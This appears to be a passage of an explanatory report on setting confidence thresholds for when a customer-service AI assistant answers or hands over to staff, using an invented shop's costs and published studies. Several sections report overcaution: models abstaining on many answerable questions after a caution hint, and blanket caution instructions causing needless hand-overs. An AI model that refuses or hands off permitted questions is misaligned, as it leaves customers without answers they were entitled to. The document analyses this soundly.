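To check the language models' ranking, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The agreement also held among questions from the same source, so the models were not just rating medical questions as riskier than trivia. This is good enough for a company to let models draft a ranking of its query types, as long as experienced staff correct it. The staff's corrections are especially important because the test used academic and general-knowledge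 questions, not customer-service chats.

The method's ratios measure how consistently reviewers agree, which may not match how much money or health is at stake. And if every reviewer always ranks errors about swollen batteries as the worst, the comparisons set no upper limit on how much worse those errors are than others.

The scale also has no natural unit. Lei and colleagues set the median error at twice the value of a right answer, partly because people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. A shop can do better by starting with an error it can price from its records. If a wrong delivery day costs $10 and a wrong warranty answer is rated 16 times as severe, the warranty error has an estimated cost of $160. For batteries, where reviewers hardly disagree, a direct estimate from accident and insurance data would be safer.

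The shop has only five query types and could rank them in a short meeting. The method is more useful when a company divides its questions into more types. Lei and colleagues used 1.25 sets per question. At that rate, 60 query types would need 75 sets, which a few reviewers could finish in an afternoon.

### From prices to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's answer is right, *E* the error cost and *H* the hand-over cost. If the assistant answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If it hands over, the loss is *H*. Handing over is cheaper when

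(1 − *p*) × *E* > *H*

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *H*/*E*

The threshold is therefore 1 − *H*/*E*. For warranty questions, where a hand-over costs $8 and an error costs $160, it is 1 − 8/160, or 0.95. At that confidence, one answer in 20 is wrong, so 20 answers cost $160 in errors, the same as 20 hand-overs.

The rule assumes that right answers cost nothing, staff always settle the question, and an answer is either right or wrong. If a hand-over costs more than an error, the threshold falls below zero and the assistant should always answer.

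Chow published the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), also credit Hellman, who worked on the problem in 1970 too. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states generally that the system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error at 1 and lets the cost of abstaining, *c*, vary by case, so the system abstains whenever its confidence is at or below 1 − *c*. Here *c* is *H*/*E*, so the same rule gives a different threshold for each query type. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the same result for language-model agents.

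Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the wider principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they share a scale. Elkan also points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best decision.

This explains why researchers often write the threshold in another form. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when

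*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

Expressed as costs, a right answer is −1, abstaining is 0 and an error is *λ*. Adding 1 to each makes the cost of a right answer 0, as in the shop, the cost of abstaining *H* = 1, and the cost of an error *E* = 1 + *λ*. Substituting these into 1 − *H*/*E* gives *λ*/(1 + *λ*), so the two formulas are the same rule in different units. The shop's prices convert to points through *λ* = *E*/*H* − 1, so a wrong warranty answer would lose 19 points. Kalai and colleagues took away one point for each wrong answer, which in effect set a threshold of 0.5.

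Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. Elkan gives the example of a well-known dataset of German loan applications, whose cost table charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps the same cash either way. The shop would make a similar mistake if it counted a $160 loss for a wrong warranty answer and also a $160 saving for a hand-over that avoided one. This would count the loss twice and raise the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975.

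### The shop's five thresholds

The shop prices a hand-over at $8 and gives each query type its own error cost. These figures are invented, like the accuracy figures. The last column shows *H*/(1 − *p*), the error cost above which handing over is cheaper than letting the AI answer.

| Query type | Error cost | Threshold | Answered correctly | Cheaper choice | Choice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
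| Order status | $10 | 0.20 | 97% | Answer | $267 |
| Return window | $40 | 0.80 | 93% | Answer | $114 |
| Warranty cover | $160 | 0.95 | 85% | Hand over | $53 |
| Hijacked account | $800 | 0.99 | 90% | Hand over | $80 |
| Swollen battery | $8,000 | 0.999 | 90% | Hand over | $80 |

If the shop uses each type's average accuracy as the assistant's confidence, it can compare the weekly cost of three policies.

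| Query type | Answer everything | One threshold of 0.90 | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Return window | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Warranty cover | $28,800 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Hijacked account | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Swollen battery | $40,000 | $40,000 | $400 |
| All types | $97,600 | $78,400 | $20,800 |

The single threshold of 0.90 is a poor policy, although it sounds careful. It saves only $1,600 a week compared with sending all 10,000 conversations to staff, which would cost $80,000. The assistant's confidence on account and battery questions is exactly 0.90, so it still answers the questions where errors cost most. Battery questions make up 0.5% of contacts but more than half of the remaining cost.

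In this example, a single threshold of 0.92 would work as well as separate ones, because the assistant's confidence happens to be above it for the types it should answer and below it for those it should hand over. The single threshold stops working as well once confidence varies within a type. The assistant should answer a return question at 85% confidence, because the expected cost is $6, less than a hand-over. It should hand over a battery question even at 98% confidence, because answering has an expected cost of $160, more than a hand-over.

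A company can also use the formula in reverse to check its prices. A threshold of *τ* implies that an error costs *H*/(1 − *τ*), so using 0.90 for every question implies that every wrong answer costs $80. A manager might think a threshold of 0.20 for order status is too low and refuse to let the assistant give delivery dates when it is less than 60% sure. This implies that the manager thinks a wrong delivery date costs at least $20, perhaps because customers lose trust in the shop, and should raise the price assigned to that error.

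The error costs don't need to be precise, because halving or doubling all of them changes none of the five decisions. If the shop halves them, the warranty threshold falls to 0.90, still above the assistant's accuracy of 0.85 on warranty questions. If it doubles them, the return threshold rises to 0.90, still below the assistant's accuracy of 0.93 on return questions. The error cost for battery questions would have to fall by 99% before the assistant should answer them. People who object to putting a price on injury can reach the same decision by sending every battery question to staff.

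The estimate of the error cost needs to be more precise when it is close to the figure in the last column. Pricing individual questions instead of whole types can also help. In Elkan's credit-card fraud example, approving a bad transaction costs the amount of that transaction. The shop could likewise use the price of the product. If a wrong warranty answer about a cheap kettle costs $40, the threshold is 0.80 and the assistant can answer at its usual 85% accuracy. If a wrong answer about a laptop costs $600, the threshold is almost 0.99 and that accuracy is too low.

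### When staff make mistakes or are busy

Staff make mistakes too, and talking to a person did not correct what the chatbot had told Moffatt. On the day of the chat, Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada representative to ask about bereavement fares. The representative gave the approximate price, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no evidence that they said anything about applying after travel.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the threshold for an AI agent that can pass its work to a stronger but imperfect model. The same algebra applies to people. If staff are right with probability *q*, a hand-over costs *H* plus an expected (1 − *q*) × *E* for their errors. The assistant should answer when

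*p* ≥ *q* − *H*/*E*

If staff err 3% of the time, the warranty threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.97 − 0.05, or 0.92. The assistant's 85% is still too low, and the other decisions don't change. But the weekly cost of the separate thresholds rises from $20,800 to $44,560. About half of the increase comes from batteries, where each hand-over now costs $248 instead of $8. Halving the staff's error rate on the 50 battery questions would save $6,000 a week, far more than the assistant could save by handling them faster.

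Shaikh's basic formula assumes that staff are equally accurate on every question. But an obscure warranty clause that confuses the assistant probably confuses some of the staff too. The shop should use a lower *q* for such questions or send them to a specialist.

The $8 price also assumes that someone is free to take the conversation. When staff are scarce, each transfer displaces another. Lei and colleagues show that a fixed limit on unnecessary refusals has the same effect as adding a charge for each one. Economists call this charge a shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce. It is zero while there is spare capacity.

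Suppose the shop's staff can take only 500 conversations a week instead of the 1,500 that the thresholds would send them. If the assistant answers, the expected cost is $800 for a battery question, $80 for a hijacked-account question and $24 for a warranty question. Staff should therefore take all 50 battery questions, all 250 account questions and 200 of the warranty questions. The assistant answers the other 1,000, and the weekly cost rises to $36,800.

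If staff could take one more hand-over, the shop would now save $16, the $24 expected loss less $8 of staff time. Adding this $16 to the original $8 raises the effective cost of a hand-over to $24, so the warranty threshold becomes 1 − 24/160, or 0.85. This equals the assistant's average accuracy, so the shop can use the confidence of individual answers to decide which 200 to transfer. The battery threshold falls only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.997. On a busy afternoon, the shop should therefore let the assistant answer more warranty questions, but not more battery questions.

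Waiting until a conversation has gone badly also makes a hand-over more expensive. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When staff stepped in because the AI had reached its technical limits, customer ratings and repeat attempts were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats handled entirely by people, though the work took longer. When the system transferred a chat because it had detected frustration or scepticism, the chat was longer and the service was worse. Some of those customers may have had harder problems. Even so, the shop shouldn't assume that a hand-over will still cost $8 if it lets the assistant try first.

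### When the type of question is unclear

All these thresholds assume that the system has sorted the question correctly. A customer who writes "Something's wrong with my phone, can I send it back?" is probably asking about the return window, but might have a swollen battery. Suppose the chance of that is 2%. The average error cost is then

0.98 × $40 + 0.02 × $8,000 = $199.20

and the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.96. The assistant is right about returns 93% of the time, so it should no longer answer straight away. A small chance of a very costly error has made an ordinary question look like a warranty question.

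This calculation may still underestimate the expected cost of answering, because it assumes the answer is wrong 7% of the time in both cases. If the assistant gives correct return instructions to someone with a swollen battery but doesn't mention safety, the answer may be wrong for that customer. Counting every such answer as an error raises the expected cost from about $14 to almost $163.

Asking "Is the phone swollen, hot or leaking?" is a better choice than immediately answering or handing over. If the customer says no, the assistant answers the return question at an expected cost of $2.80. If the customer says yes, it hands over for $8. The average cost is $2.90, plus the value of the time the customer spends on the question. Handing over every such message would cost $8, so the question is worth asking if that time is worth less than about $5.10.

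Shaikh similarly points out that when an agent is partway through a task, a rule that compares only finishing and handing over ignores the value of evidence that may arrive at the next step. For the shop, that evidence is the customer's reply, which is valuable because it could change what the assistant does. The same safety question would waste the time of a customer who had asked only when a parcel would arrive.

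## Measuring confidence separately for each query type

To use a threshold, the company needs a confidence figure to compare with it. So far the invented shop has used each query type's average accuracy, which treats every warranty answer as equally likely to be right. A figure that varied from answer to answer would be better. There are several ways to get one, but a figure can score very well on the usual test and still be useless for deciding which answers to hand over.

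### Expected calibration error

The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of them that are right, *c*ₖ is their average confidence, and *N* is the total number of answers. A perfect ECE is zero. The assistant from the earlier example that was right 75% of the time at both 0.9 and 0.6 confidence has an ECE of 0.15. Lin and colleagues warn that changing the number or width of the bins can change which method looks best.

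The assistant can get an almost perfect ECE by reporting the shop's average accuracy as its confidence for every query, even though the first example showed that this average is a poor confidence figure. If it reports 94% every time, all its answers fall into one bin, 94.35% of them are right, and the ECE is 0.0035.

| Query type | Reported confidence | Answered correctly | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
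| Order status | 94% | 97% | 3 points too low |
| Return window | 94% | 93% | 1 point too high |
| Warranty cover | 94% | 85% | 9 points too high |
| Hijacked account | 94% | 90% | 4 points too high |
| Swollen battery | 94% | 90% | 4 points too high |

The nine-point gap on warranties can be expensive. If staff err 3% of the time, the warranty threshold is 0.92, so an assistant that reports 0.94 answers all 1,200 warranty questions each week. Each answer has an expected cost of $24, while a hand-over costs $12.80 including staff errors. The confidence figure passed its test, but relying on it loses the shop $13,440 a week. Averaging the table's gaps by volume would hardly help, since order-status questions dominate and the average is only about 0.03, so the shop has to check the gap for each query type separately.

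Real models show the same pattern. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports a calibration error of 0.02 for one model over five subjects combined. In virology, the worst subject, the error was 250% higher. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for poorly calibrated groups of questions without defining the groups in advance, using 12 models and four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. The worst group held 41% of the test questions on average. The models were base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so the gaps in a deployed assistant may be larger or smaller.

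The shop's five query types may also be the wrong groups. An assistant could be well calibrated on warranty questions overall but overconfident on those about refurbished products or those asked in Spanish. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains multicalibration, the stricter requirement that confidence match results in every group on a list, even where the groups overlap.

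### Telling good answers from bad

If the shop corrects the warranty figure to 0.85, that is still below the 0.95 threshold, so all 1,200 questions go to staff, which costs $9,600 a week.

Now suppose a better confidence figure splits the same warranty questions into two halves, one that the assistant answers with 98% accuracy and one with 72%. Its average accuracy is still 85%, so it is no better at answering warranty questions than before. The assistant answers the 600 questions in the first half, gets 12 wrong and causes $1,920 of losses. Staff answer the other 600 for $4,800. The total cost is $6,720, a saving of $2,880 a week.

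The split saves money only if it puts some answers above the threshold. If the halves were 94% and 76% accurate, answering even the better half would cost $9.60 a question, so the shop should still hand over everything.

A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The shop's 98/72 split has an AUROC of about 0.75.

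*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration reveals little about AUROC. On 1,953 test answers, models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.61. Standard corrections cut the ECE to between 0.009 and 0.034 but left the AUROC between 0.61 and 0.64. A separate model the researchers trained to predict errors had a worse ECE than the corrected scores, 0.107, but a much better AUROC, 0.863. A buyer who compared only ECE would have picked the corrected scores, which barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

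Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) illustrate the limit with a small example in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, but anyone who noticed that an answer belonged to the group with this mistake could predict the error. If the original confidence was 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 lowers the average squared error (the Brier score) from 0.17 to 0.16. Adjusting the confidence further can't remove the remaining 0.16, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Removing it requires new information about the question or the reply.

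### Five ways to obtain a figure

The easiest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This needs only text, so it works with any model. But the stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, and Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers. Hayes and colleagues found many answers with a stated confidence of 100% that their own error predictor gave less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of them were wrong.

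A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each candidate. Some model providers share these token probabilities with customers, but many don't. The probabilities are hard to interpret in free text because the model splits probability between phrases like "You have 30 days" and "The window is 30 days", even though they mean the same thing. A long reply also gets a lower total probability than a short one, whether or not it is right.

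A company can avoid both problems by asking a closed question with one-token answers, such as "Does the warranty cover this? A: yes, B: no", and reading the probability of each letter. It can also show the model its own reply and read the probability of the word "True". The model needs to have few options to choose from. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) tested a controller that picked one of 729 ways to set up a language model for each task. The controller's probability for its choice averaged 0.0014, about 1 in 729, while the tasks succeeded roughly 60% of the time. A company that applied almost any threshold to that probability would hand over every task.

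Another approach is to generate the answer several times and measure how often the versions agree in meaning. This too needs only text, but Hayes and colleagues estimate that it costs five to ten times as much as a single answer. Guesses tend to vary, so the method works when the model is guessing, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake, as it would if every attempt relied on the same outdated warranty page. Hayes and colleagues tested several versions of the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, but did little better than chance on hard reasoning questions, and drawing more samples didn't help.

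The shop can also check a reply against the documents the system retrieved. A program splits the reply into claims, and a second model looks for a passage that supports each one. An unsupported claim lowers the confidence. This requires the retrieved text, which the shop normally has if it runs the search itself. The check catches invented policies but misses replies that accurately repeat the wrong document, such as the warranty for new laptops when the customer has a refurbished one. That is a serious gap, because Wu and colleagues' system ranked the right help entry first only 56% of the time.

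The last method is to train a second model on past answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong. Hayes and colleagues built one that reads the question and the reply and returns a probability that the reply is right. It doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, and a small version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on 13 models that were not used in its training, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but fell to between 0.56 and 0.65 on some expert-level tests. The researchers trained it on English benchmark questions and warn that its probabilities may be inaccurate elsewhere. It also can't take the shop's current warranty terms into account unless the shop supplies them.

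All five methods become less reliable when the assistant carries out a task with many steps, such as cancelling an order and issuing a refund. If each of ten steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task has about a 90% chance. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that neither token probabilities nor stated confidence was enough to spot failures in long tasks like these.

### Combining signals in content moderation

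A company can combine several signals. The moderation system in *LLM Performance Predictors* does this with a second model that learns when to send a decision to a person.

A language model first judges whether a post or video contains a given type of content, such as violence. It must answer with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, or 3 if the policy's definition is inconclusive. The system then collects the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, the model's stated confidence, and a flag for either kind of inconclusive answer. A ridge regression, which is a simple statistical method, gives each of these signals a weight and keeps the weights small so that overlapping signals don't distort the result. The system converts the regression's output to a probability that the language model is right. Finally, it tries thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on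 separate examples and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

The researchers tested seven language models on 1,680 texts and nine on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, AUROC rose from 0.84 with the best single token-probability signal to 0.93 with the second model. Human reviews fell from 331 to 148, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

The study overstates that saving because its formula charges the system for every error it misses and also credits it for every error it catches. This counts the same loss twice, as in Elkan's loan example described earlier. The published totals imply that the second model caught about 100 of 150 errors with 148 reviews, while the single signal caught about 103 with 331 reviews. If each loss is counted once, the cost is roughly $123 for the second model and $219 for the single signal, compared with $127 for trusting every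 decision.

The second model found nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, but it saved almost nothing compared with having no reviews. One reason is the threshold, which should have been 0.36 because a review cost 64% as much as an error. Double counting raises it to 0.68. A threshold based on corrected costs might have saved more.

The results on the videos were mixed. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AUROC fell from 0.75 with a single signal to 0.68 with the second model. The videos were harder to judge, and the second model had only about 800 training examples for them, compared with 3,500 for the texts.

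Two details would also apply to a shop. Removing stated confidence from the combined signals raised the study's own cost measure by roughly 5% to 15%, so a poor signal can still improve a combination that includes better ones. The flag for an inconclusive definition is also useful by itself. If the warranty policy is unclear, the same question will need a person every week until someone rewrites the policy.

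The study assigned the same cost to every error, which the paper lists as a limitation. A shop could use the study's method to estimate the chance of an error, then apply a separate threshold to each query type.

### A quoting assistant with fixed rules

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes an assistant that helps sales staff revise quotes for business customers. When a customer asks for a discount or a different quantity, the assistant decides whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold, and whether a manager should see the request. Ordinary code calculates every price and profit margin. A language model receives those figures with eight similar past cases and answers two multiple-choice questions whose options are single tokens.

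The probabilities of those options were well calibrated without any training. For the decision to commit, their ECE was 0.016, against 0.125 when the same model output its confidence as a number. Liu and Du then used a separate set of cases to find the lowest confidence threshold for each decision at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. The thresholds were 0.739 for committing and 0.619 for escalating. When confidence is below the threshold, a slower model re-evaluates the question, and if its confidence is also low, the salesperson decides.

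Two rules override the confidence figures. A margin below 5% or a discount above 8% always goes to a manager, whatever the models' output.

In a test with 1,512 simulated decisions, the rules sent 42.5% to a manager. The assistant settled 38.0% by itself and left 19.5% to the salesperson. It was right on 89.4% of the commit-or-hold decisions it settled, just short of the target and the same as a simple program that followed the pricing rules. The assistant made 15 commitments that later fell below the minimum margin, compared with the program's 26, but it also sent managers 90 requests that didn't need a manager.

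The confidence figures were less useful for rare dangers. Of the 49 risky cases in the test that neither rule covered, the assistant escalated 11, passed 23 to the salesperson and missed 15. The slower model was little help as a second opinion. In a smaller comparison, it chose the same option as the faster model in all 53 decisions that the faster model had made with high confidence.

The shop should be careful about copying the 10% target, because it is an average error rate. If confidence is calibrated, a decision accepted at exactly 0.739 has a 26% chance of being wrong, and safer decisions bring the average down. Accepting that decision makes sense only if an error costs less than about four times as much as a hand-over, but in the shop a wrong warranty answer costs 20 times as much. A threshold based on error cost applies to each answer, so safe answers to easy questions can't justify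 accepting risky ones.

Liu and Du also check that every number in a drafted message matches a value that the code calculated, and none of 100 test messages failed. A shop could use a similar check for refund amounts and dates, but would need to make it stricter. The published version allows any whole number from 0 to 10, so an invented "within 7 days" would pass.

### Recalibration by query type

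Recalibration converts a raw confidence score into the share of answers with that score that turn out to be right. The shop takes a random sample of conversations of one type, and trained staff mark each answer right or wrong. If the assistant stated 100% confidence in 200 of the sampled warranty answers and 180 were right, the system from then on treats a stated 100% on a warranty question as 90%.

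With more data, the shop can fit a curve instead of correcting one score at a time. Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which is more flexible but more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

The sample should include draft answers to questions that the assistant handed over. Otherwise the shop learns only about answers above the threshold and cannot tell whether to lower it.

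Applying a single correction to all query types can make calibration worse for some of them. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to all the answers together, calibration improved overall but often got worse in groups that had been well calibrated before. Correcting each type separately avoids this if there is enough data for each. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrected the scores of language models that grade other models' answers, found that one method of correcting by group beat overall correction in every comparison. Two other group methods sometimes failed to beat it, mostly on the two smallest datasets.

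How much labelled data the shop needs depends on how close its accuracy is to the threshold. With 100 labelled examples, Hayes and colleagues cut the average ECE of their error predictor on four unfamiliar models from 0.259 to 0.058. But if the shop labels 100 warranty answers and finds 85 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. To measure accuracy near the 0.95 threshold to within one point, it would need about 1,800 labels, all from answers with similar confidence.

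Order status, returns and warranties each bring in more than 1,000 queries a week, so the shop can collect 1,000 labels for each type if enough reviewers are available. It should then test the correction on conversations it didn't use for fitting, and compare weekly costs as well as calibration. Dey and colleagues found that a more accurate confidence score did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

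### When there are too few cases

For the most dangerous questions, even a perfect record may prove little. If the assistant's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*

Making no errors in 300 cases is therefore evidence that the AI's error rate is below about 1%, as the 0.99 threshold for hijacked-account queries requires. The shop gets 250 of these queries a week, so the test would take a little over a week.

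The battery threshold is 0.999, which allows an error rate of 0.1%. To support a claim that the assistant meets it, the shop would need about 3,000 cases without an error. At 50 battery queries a week, the test would last 60 weeks, and a single error would extend it to about 95. By then the shop would probably have changed its products, its safety advice and the language model, so the early results would no longer describe the current assistant. At its present accuracy of 90%, the assistant would almost certainly fail the test in the first week.

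Having staff write the test questions would be faster, but the questions would cover only the situations staff thought of. Real customers describe swollen batteries in unexpected ways, such as saying that the screen is lifting or the case no longer fits.

The shop should therefore use a fixed rule for batteries, like the margin and discount limits in the quoting assistant. Program code sends every battery query to a person, whatever the confidence figure. The rule works only if the system recognises battery queries, so the shop should use its test questions to check that it does. Recognition is also easier to test safely, because mistakenly sending someone with a cracked screen to the battery team costs only $8.

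## Telling a model the stakes, and whether it acts on them

A company that has estimated what its assistant's mistakes cost still has to make the assistant act on those estimates. It can include them in the model's instructions, or it can have the model draft answers and use ordinary program code to select which ones to send. In tests of written instructions, many models hold back more when asked to, but few hold back by the right amount when told what a mistake costs.

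### Four ways to encode caution

The invented shop could make its assistant careful about warranty questions in any of these ways.

| Method | Warranty example | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | "Hand over if you are unsure." | Its chance of being right, and how sure is sure enough |
| Stated penalty or threshold | "A wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a hand-over." | Its chance of being right, and whether that is high enough at this price |
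| Fixed rule by topic | "Hand over every question about water damage." | Whether the question is about that topic |
| Rule in software | Code hands over any draft with confidence below 0.95. | Only the answer, plus a confidence figure if the shop asks for one |

The general instruction is the easiest to write, but it also applies to questions that need no extra care. Suppose it led the assistant to hand over 10% of order-status questions, or 600 a week. Those hand-overs would cost the shop $4,800 and save it only $1,800, even if they included all 180 wrong answers.

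A prompt can state a different penalty for each query type, but whoever writes it must not confuse the two units described earlier, cost ratios and points penalties. A wrong delivery day costs 1.25 times as much as a hand-over, so the threshold is 0.20. Entering 1.25 as a points penalty would raise the threshold to 0.56.

A fixed rule doesn't require a probability, so it suits battery questions, where the shop will never have enough cases to measure one. But it covers only the situations someone thought to list, and its reliability depends on what applies it. Code applies the rule every time it detects the topic, while a model may overlook it in a long prompt.

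### What a request for caution achieves

The same warning can affect models very differently. In the experiment described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues told models that some questions might have no right answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, abstained on only 4%, so few that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

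Lei and colleagues compared two requests on the UtilityBench questions described earlier. Half of the questions have a known answer, and the other half call for a refusal because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. The first request, the refusal hint, asked the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident, and otherwise to write "I cannot answer". The second asked it to assess the real-world consequences of a mistake first, then be helpful if they were minor and cautious if they were serious.

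The score runs from 0, the worst possible result on these questions, to 1, the best. It weights each wrong answer by severity, and needless refusals also lower the score.

| Model | No request | Refusal hint | Judge the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

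The plain hint helped all four models by a useful amount. Asking them to judge the consequences worked slightly better for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but did almost nothing for Qwen3.7 Plus and little for GPT-5.6 Luna. On this evidence, a company that wants a model to be more cautious when the stakes are higher should not rely on the second request, even though it is the natural choice.

The hint would probably help a shop less than it helped here. Without it, all four models answered more than 70% of the questions, although only half had an answer, so almost any increase in refusals was likely to help. Most questions to a shop do have an answer. The hint also lowered Qwen3.7 Plus's share of right answers on the answerable questions from 73.5% to 67.8%. A similar fall across the shop's 10,000 weekly contacts would send staff more than 500 questions a week that the assistant would otherwise have answered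 correctly.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer as a number should solve the problem of blanket caution, since the shop could set a low penalty for delivery dates and a high one for warranties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, between 0.1 and 100. A model should answer if it is at least 9% sure at the lowest penalty and at least 99% sure at the highest.

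The models included GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two open models that reason at length before replying. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a set of school mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. How often the models declined to answer barely changed as the penalty rose. They kept answering almost every question, even the expert ones, most of which they got wrong.

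Their stated confidence barely changed either, which is correct. The models failed at deciding whether to answer. On the expert questions, at penalties of 10 or more, their choices agreed with their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. A second prompt told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

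The wording may have contributed, because both prompts also asked for the model's "best answer", which a model could take as a request to answer regardless. GPT-5-mini, one of the ten models, evidently can abstain. It gave no answer to 63% of the short factual questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, even though no penalty was mentioned.

Kalai and colleagues also tested models with stated stakes, and the models did respond. They gave the same short factual questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each question came with a threshold and a matching reward for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the model should abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right, and abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer. The thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to losing 0, 1, 3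 and 9 points for a wrong answer. In all cases but one, models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

The table below gives the results at a penalty of 1, in points per 100 questions. In the agreement check described earlier, the model answers twice and the system abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Neither | Stated rule | Agreement check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
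| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models. The check alone helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than the rule alone, even though models using only the check were given no information about the penalty. Using both worked best for every model.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, while a program that refused every question would have scored zero. The models became more cautious as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. This matters for the shop because its warranty threshold of 0.95 is higher than any that Kalai and colleagues tried.

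### Abstaining often is different from following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why a company can be wrong to conclude that a threshold in its prompt worked just because the assistant then hands over far more questions. Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on four small open models, each at three stages of training.

At a threshold of 0.75, these models abstained on 20% of questions on average. That rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the offer of a standard phrase rather than to the threshold.

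Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models also contradicted themselves on the same question, for example by abstaining at a threshold of 0.5 and answering at 0.9. On up to 40% of questions, one model made a set of decisions that no fixed estimate of its accuracy could explain.

In another test, Moon gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that the answer was right and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Even a model that responded to the threshold fairly gradually would have scored about 0.22.

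Moon's main models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial models, which have far more. Larger models do better but are still inexact. Moon notes that when Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold, their models abstained more as it rose, yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so even a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model that applied the threshold properly would have answered them all.

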